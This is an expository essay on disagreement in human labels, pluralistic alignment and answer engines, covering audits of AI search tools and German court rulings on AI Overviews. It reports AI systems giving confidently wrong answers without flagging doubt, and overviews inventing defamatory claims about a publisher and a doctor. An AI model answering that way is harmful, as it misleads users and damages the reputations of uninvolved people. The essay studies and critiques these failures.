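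They reasoned that careless errors should scatter the ratings in a single bell curve around the right answer. For each pair they fitted one curve to most of the ratings, then a mixture that could include several curves, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but 20 percent had a second group with more than a fifth of the weight. For example, people were divided over whether swatting something always means hitting it with force.

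In a smaller follow-up, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts may explain part of the increase.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the sources of disagreement by treating each label as a sum:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + lasting tendency of the person + passing noise

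A person without medical training may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time, while someone who knows the order of the planets may get it wrong once because they are tired. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these components in another set of sentence pairs. They also offer a version in which each person has their own true answer, and a way to test which version suits a given task.

To tell a lasting tendency from noise, researchers need to ask the same person the same question more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers on controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six cases within each session as well as between sessions, which helps to distinguish a slip from a change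 of mind. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their view of whether some fact about a patient mattered while they were explaining that view, so they may not have had a settled opinion for a survey to record.

The data that companies use to train chatbots contains similar disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between chatbot replies. People disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Agreement can also mislead. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes an item on which 82 of 100 people took technological progress to mean progress in electronics, although other kinds of technology exist.

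A majority label discards all of this. Suppose 60 percent of a population considers an action wrong, and three people chosen at random vote on it. The chance that at least two of them call it wrong is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The label will therefore be "wrong" about 65 percent of the time and "not wrong" the other 35 percent. Either way, it looks the same as a label everyone would agree on.

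### Three alternatives to a single verdict

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model can reflect more than one view. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. A steerable model answers from a specified viewpoint. A distributional model, asked the same question many times, gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

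Steerable answers fit the oracle framing best, because naming the viewpoint often gives the question a determinate answer. But it can be hard to tell whether a model has adopted the viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of different organizations. In one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the policy. Such models could give different answers on a new kind of case, so checking their answers alone isn't enough.

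*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used tests of distributional answers, both based on opinion surveys. One of them, OpinionQA, compares how often a model and the public choose each option. For a question with *N* options in order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," the score is

1 − *d*/(*N* − 1)

where *d* is the average number of steps by which the model's answers would have to move to match the public's. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options and a model always picks the first, *d* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and the score is about 0.67. A model that matches the split scores 1.

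Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes a strange oracle, because a person who asks once gets a randomly drawn verdict and no sign that the next person may get the opposite. Reporting the percentages would avoid this.

A range of answers suits open questions better than a single answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that long chatbot replies usually include a few perspectives already. An earlier system combined a main model, several models trained on particular communities and another model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training one small model to do all of this. In either design, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, which may be as contested as the original question. Social acceptability is a poor guide, because in the American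 South of 1800 it would have admitted defenses of slavery and excluded support for same-sex marriage.

### When the evidence is one-sided

Presenting every dispute as open can also mislead, because the number of people who disagree does not measure how uncertain the facts are. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a reply that gives equal space to both sides suggests that researchers are divided, when large studies have found no link.

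AI companies have tried to write rules that allow for this. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguished three kinds of questions. On factual questions with a broad consensus, the model was to state the consensus clearly. On moral questions, it was generally to give context and a range of perspectives without taking a side, but to say plainly that violations of basic human rights are wrong. On subjective questions, it was to explain the assumptions behind different answers. These are sensible defaults, but sorting a question into one of the three kinds already requires judging whether it has an answer.

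Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. The test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting each party's health policy, and compares the quality of the replies. Equal help is a reasonable standard for those essays, but it would be a bad one for a pair of requests to explain why the measles vaccine works and why it doesn't.

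Many contested questions are partly factual and partly moral. The answer to "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" depends partly on how well the vaccine works and how often it causes harm, and partly on how much weight to give to parents' choices. A good reply would state that the vaccine is highly effective and that serious side effects are rare, without presenting an opposing view on either fact. It would then explain why people who accept both facts still disagree about requiring the vaccine.

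## Answer engines and the single composed answer

For most of the web's history, search engines returned a ranked list of pages. Someone who typed "should schools require the measles vaccine" could see that a health agency, a parents' group and a newspaper columnist had each written something different. An answer engine is a search product that composes a single answer instead, so software determines how much of the sources' disagreement appears in it.

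### From ranked pages to one answer

Wolfram Alpha, an early answer engine that the software company Wolfram Research opened to the public in 2009, hardly used the web. It computes answers from formulas and from data that the company's staff have collected and checked. It works much like BASEBALL on a far larger scale, and it shows how it has interpreted each question. Someone who types "mercury" gets facts about the planet, a note that the program has assumed this meaning, and a link to the metal. This lets users see the ambiguity, but the program can answer only questions that its data and formulas cover.

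Google's featured snippets, introduced in 2014, quote a passage from one web page in a box above the other results. The passage has a named source, but its position suggests that it is the answer. In 2018 Google acknowledged that a snippet could agree with the wording of the question. People who asked whether reptiles are good pets wanted the same information as people who asked whether they are bad pets, but the two groups got opposite answers.

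Some questions should not have had a snippet. In June 2021, people who searched for the ugliest language in India got the answer "Kannada," a language with tens of millions of speakers, and Google apologized. In August 2022, Google announced that it had become better at recognizing false premises and now displayed 40 percent fewer snippets for such questions. Its example was a search for when Snoopy, the cartoon dog, assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which had produced the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. A search engine can abstain by removing the snippet with little loss to the user, who still has the list of pages.

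Perplexity, launched in December 2022, writes its own answer to each question and attaches numbered links. In May 2024 Google began putting composed answers called AI Overviews above search results for American users. ChatGPT gained a search function that October, and Google later added AI Mode, a separate tab for composed answers and follow-up questions. By March 2025 nearly a quarter of Americans said they had used AI in place of a search engine, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Unlike a snippet, which repeats something a person wrote, a composed answer can contain claims that appear on no page.

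### One question through an answer engine

Companies publish few details of their systems, but most answer engines follow roughly the same steps. Suppose someone asks, "How long does cooked rice last?" Britain's Food Standards Agency recommends eating leftover rice within a day, while the US Department of Agriculture says that cooked leftovers in general keep for three to four days in a fridge.

1. Rewriting. A language model turns the question into one or more searches, such as "cooked rice fridge how many days" and "reheated rice food poisoning." The person never mentioned a fridge. If the rice has been on the counter since lunch, the system is already answering a different question.
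2. Retrieval. The system looks for passages that match. Many systems represent the search and each passage as lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and rank the passages by the product *q* · *d*, which is large when the two texts are about similar things. A passage that recommends one day and a passage that recommends four can score equally well, because both are about storing rice.
3. Selection. The system keeps a few of the passages for the language model to read. If 4 of 20 relevant pages give the one-day limit and the system picks 5 pages at random, the chance that it misses all 4 is C(16, 5)/C(20, 5), or about 28 percent. A ranking that favors American sites would make this more likely.
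4. Composition. The language model writes the answer from the selected passages. If it has both kinds of advice, it can report that two agencies disagree, choose one, or merge them into "one to four days." The merged version makes it look as if some rice spoils faster, when the real difference is in how cautious the agencies are.
5. Citation. The system attaches links to sentences. A link to the British page after "one to four days" looks like support, but the page contradicts most of that range.

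The first step can hide the fact that a question was unclear, and the third or fourth can hide disagreement, so the finished answer shows no trace of either. A list of pages doesn't always prevent this, since many people open only the first result, but they can at least see whose advice they are reading.

Handling conflicting sources is hard even for a system that finds them all. A good answer keeps both versions if the sources disagree because the question is ambiguous, but drops one if it is wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that mixes ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant documents. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, gave exactly the right set of answers only about 33 percent of the time.

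Models also judge sources differently from people. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models real web pages that argued for opposite answers to controversial questions. The models relied mainly on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features people care about, such as scientific references. Newer models may weigh evidence better, but they can only weigh the pages that earlier steps kept.

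### Whether people should get direct answers

*Rethinking Search* (2021), by Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google, argues for direct answers on the grounds that people who need information would usually rather ask an expert, and that search engines return documents only because they can't do what an expert does. The language models of the time could write fluent answers, but the paper calls them "dilettantes" because they had no real understanding of the subject and couldn't justify what they wrote. It proposes replacing the search index with a single model that learns both the content of documents and which document each piece of content came from, so that it can answer and cite. Most current engines instead keep the index, use it to find pages, and give those pages to a language model.

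One of the paper's examples was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine, and its standard for a good answer included a range of perspectives. An engine that hides disagreement doesn't meet that standard, so its failure isn't an argument against the proposal. Direct answers also have advantages for simple questions. Someone who wants to know when the next train leaves gains nothing from choosing among ten websites, and a blind person using a screen reader may find going through them especially tiresome.

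*The Dilemma of the Direct Answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) describes a trade-off between convenience and diligence. A direct answer saves people the work of reading the sources, but reading them is how people would have found out that the answer was wrong or disputed. The trade-off is sharpest with voice assistants, which usually read out one answer and give no sign that there are others.

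In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) object that finding a fact is only one reason to search. Someone just diagnosed with an illness may not know what to ask. By reading a patients' forum, a hospital page and a medical review, she learns which words doctors use, which treatments they argue about and which websites she trusts. Shah and Bender argue that removing these steps makes it harder to verify information, learn how to judge sources and come across things one wasn't looking for.

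People can ask a chatbot as many follow-up questions as they like, which is a good defense of the single answer when they know what is missing from it. The patient can ask about side effects, but she has no reason to ask whether specialists disagree about surgery if the first answer never mentions it. Shah and Bender's argument is much weaker for questions about train times. Since people type both kinds of question into the same box, the engine has to infer from a few words whether someone wants a fact or an overview.

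### Audits of answer engines

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, compares how 21 people used answer engines and ordinary search. The participants' complaints led to a list of 16 limitations, including overconfident language, citations that misrepresented their sources and a lack of opposing viewpoints. A study of 21 people is a good way to find such problems, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers then defined eight automatic measures and applied them to You.com's chatbot, Perplexity and Bing Chat. All three often gave one-sided answers to questions people debate, Perplexity most of all.

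The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a larger test, which Columbia Journalism Review published in March 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok-3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it expressed doubt about only 15 answers and never declined to answer. One might expect this of a model trained to guess. The paid tools gave confident wrong answers more often than the free ones.

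The researchers chose excerpts for which a normal Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so conventional search did very well on the same task. People seldom use an answer engine to trace a quotation, though. The test shows that the tools cited sources badly and rarely flagged their errors, but not that 60 percent of their everyday answers are wrong.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. The journalists graded more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Twenty percent had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI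 Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. ASIS International reports that 31 percent had problems with sources and 81 percent had a problem of some kind.

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. It had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. A companion guide by the BBC and EBU lists other types of failure, including an overconfident tone and answers that change inappropriately with the wording of the question, much as Google's snippets about reptiles did.

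A 2026 audit of AI Overviews suggests that accuracy and citation can move in opposite directions. The New York Times commissioned it from the AI company Oumi, and JetStream's *AI Advisory* summarizes the results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3. But the share of accurate answers that their sources didn't properly support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Multiplying these figures gives the following shares of all answers:

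| Date | Accurate and supported | Accurate but unsupported | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| February 2026 | 40% | 51% | 9% |

Someone who believed every answer would have been better off in February, but someone who checked the links would have been worse off, because they could have confirmed fewer of the correct answers. In terms of the six conditions, the engine improved on availability and got worse on checkability.

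JetStream also cites an estimate that Google produces tens of millions of inaccurate answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million. That calculation assumes every search displays an overview and ordinary searches are as hard as the questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI picked because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong. The true number is probably much lower. SimpleQA also includes only questions with a single undisputed answer, so the audit can't show how overviews handle questions like the one about rice. The audit did find that overviews could give conflicting answers within seconds, and that a single blog post could lead Google to present false information.

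### Old models and missing baselines

One objection to these audits is that they describe products that no longer exist. Journalists ran the EBU study's tests in June and July 2025, and every company has since replaced its models. The share of answers about BBC news with significant problems had already fallen from 51 percent in the BBC's first study to 37 percent in this one. Academic publishing adds to the delay. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports on 2026 research into how chatbots respond to repeated false claims, but the seven models covered include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which few people still use.

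The objection is a strong reason not to quote 45 or 60 percent as today's error rate. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about citations, because citations got worse in the Oumi audit when Google moved to a newer model. A better model also can't restore a disagreement that was lost before it started writing, although it may run more searches.

None of the audits measured how often people go wrong without an answer engine. Someone who reads three web pages about a news story may also come away with a false belief, and the pages contain mistakes. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories. They reported errors in about 61 percent of the local news and feature stories. That figure isn't comparable with the EBU's 81 percent, because the graders and the definition of an error were different, but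 it shows that answer engines shouldn't be judged against an error rate of zero.

The journalists who graded answers in the EBU study worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers. The EBU (2025) announced the results while pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. These interests are a reason to want independent tests, but they don't explain why the same journalists found more than twice as many significant problems in Gemini's answers as in the other assistants'.

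### Who asserts the answer

An oracle in a thought experiment returns only the correct answer, so nobody asks whose statement it is. German courts have had to decide whose statement a real answer engine's output is, because a person or company harmed by a false answer needs somebody to sue. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house's online shop and *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggests this word after the shop's name. The search contained only these two terms and no question, but the AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies and stated that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions.

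The publisher complained by letter, email and Google's online form, then applied for an injunction. On May 28 the court granted most of it. According to the published judgment, LG München I (2026), an overview is Google's own statement and differs from a list of search results. It evaluates the results in its own words and under its own headings, and only Google can influence the algorithms that produce it. The judges gave the most weight to the overview's claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning about other companies, which didn't mention the publisher.

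Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker doesn't normally escape liability for a statement just because others can disprove it. German press law has long protected people against false headlines, because many readers look only at the front page, and the court applied the same reasoning to overviews. It added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This is a legal version of Potthast and colleagues' dilemma, since a company that sells convenience can't easily blame its users for a lack of diligence.

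The court also considered what would happen if nobody counted as the speaker. The publisher couldn't sue the law firm, which had written nothing about it. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, a company harmed by a false claim that took some work to disprove would have no remedy against anyone.

The court treated the overview as Google's statement and held the company responsible for it, even though nobody at Google held the opinion it expressed. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the court classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. The judges gave it less protection because an algorithm produced it and it expressed no person's conviction. The publisher lost on two points because it failed to disprove a claim about a debt collection agency and because another statement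 it complained of appeared in neither overview.

Google told a technology news site that its overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. The company also said it would appeal the German ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

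Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court sided with Google on this question. A perfume company had objected that when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands, overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations. The court (LG Berlin II, 2026) described the composed answers as a new format for search results. It held that a reasonably attentive user expects a summary of other people's pages and that Google doesn't steer the content, which depends on what third parties have published.

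The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The perfume case was about trademarks, and the company could win only if Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The sources there did recommend the imitations, whereas no source had accused the Munich publisher. But the courts do disagree about what ordinary readers think they are reading. The Berlin judges thought the links make it clear that Google is summarizing others, while the Munich judges thought a self-contained answer gives readers no reason to look further. Neither court relied on a survey of users, though researchers could test this.

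Other German courts have mostly leaned toward Munich's view. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Hamburg decision against a chatbot's fabrication and a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm under unfair-competition law. In the Hamm case, a consumer association sued the operator of a medical practice's website over its chatbot's false statements. The Hamm judgment isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

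In September 2026 a court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. When a doctor's name was searched together with the word for a suspension from work, AI Mode said that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in employment lawsuits. All of this had happened to a different professor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act. The judges pointed out that Google would have found the statements to be false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This suggests that the AI could give the right answer, but only to someone who already suspected that the first one was wrong.

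An earlier case in Frankfurt shows why it is hard to say whether a composed answer is false. Plastic surgeons objected to an overview about penis enlargement, and in September 2025 the court rejected their application because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. A reader who stopped after the first sentence might still have formed a false belief. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges nevertheless thought Google could be liable for an objectively incorrect overview.

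Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares an overview to a newspaper article, since both involve editorial discretion in rewriting what others have said. On this view, choosing "three to four days" over "one day" is an editorial decision, and somebody should be responsible for it. Liability gives a company a reason to check its answers and to return plain links when it can't. It may also make the company too cautious. The Munich court required Google to prove the damaging factual claims it had published, so an engine might leave out real scams that are hard to prove. People who search for a company's name before paying would then lose a useful warning.

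### What the reader learns

A correct, well-cited answer may still leave its reader with less understanding than a search would have. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett describe several roles that scientists imagine for AI, including "AI as Oracle," a tool that searches, evaluates and summarizes a scientific literature too large for anyone to read. They warn that scientists who rely on such tools may think they understand more than they do.

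Messeri and Crockett distinguish three illusions. A biologist who reads a clear AI summary of why a species is declining may believe she could explain the decline herself, and discover that she can't only when a student asks how one step leads to the next. She may also believe that the summary covers every plausible cause, when it covers only those that the tool handles well. And she may think the summary is neutral, although people chose the data and the training behind it. If a whole field uses the same few tools, these errors are harder to catch because fewer colleagues approach the subject differently. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on psychology and the philosophy of science, and don't measure how often these illusions occur. Review articles, which scientists have long relied on, carry similar risks, but their authors are named and rivals criticize them.

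Experiments with the general public give some support to the first illusion. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In one, people learned about planting a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a web search and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used ChatGPT felt less invested in their advice, which was shorter and less original. Other people were also less likely to follow it.

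To test whether the difference arose only because the composed answers contained less information, Melumad and Yun gave some participants the same facts either as one summary or spread over separate web pages. The difference remained, even when the summary included live links. They conclude that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine the information themselves. But feeling that one has learned little isn't the same as scoring low on a test of knowledge, and someone who only wants to know how far apart to plant tomatoes doesn't need to learn deeply.

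Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found a similar trade-off in *Cognitive Ease at a Cost*. They asked 91 university students to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe and to make a recommendation. Students who used ChatGPT found the task less demanding than students who used Google, but justified their recommendations less well. The question suits this comparison because the evidence is mixed, so a good justification has to weigh it.

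Composed answers can also affect which questions people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people who researched controversial topics through a conversational system asked more questions that favored their existing opinions than people who used ordinary search. The effect was stronger when the system's answers supported those opinions.

The evidence on everyday decisions is more favorable. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people chose between cars using either a language model or a search engine. Those using the language model finished faster, with fewer queries, and were about as accurate on routine comparisons. But when the model gave a wrong figure, they tended to accept it. In a second experiment, the researchers colored figures in the answer according to the model's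 confidence in them. People then caught more of the errors without having to go back to a list of search results.
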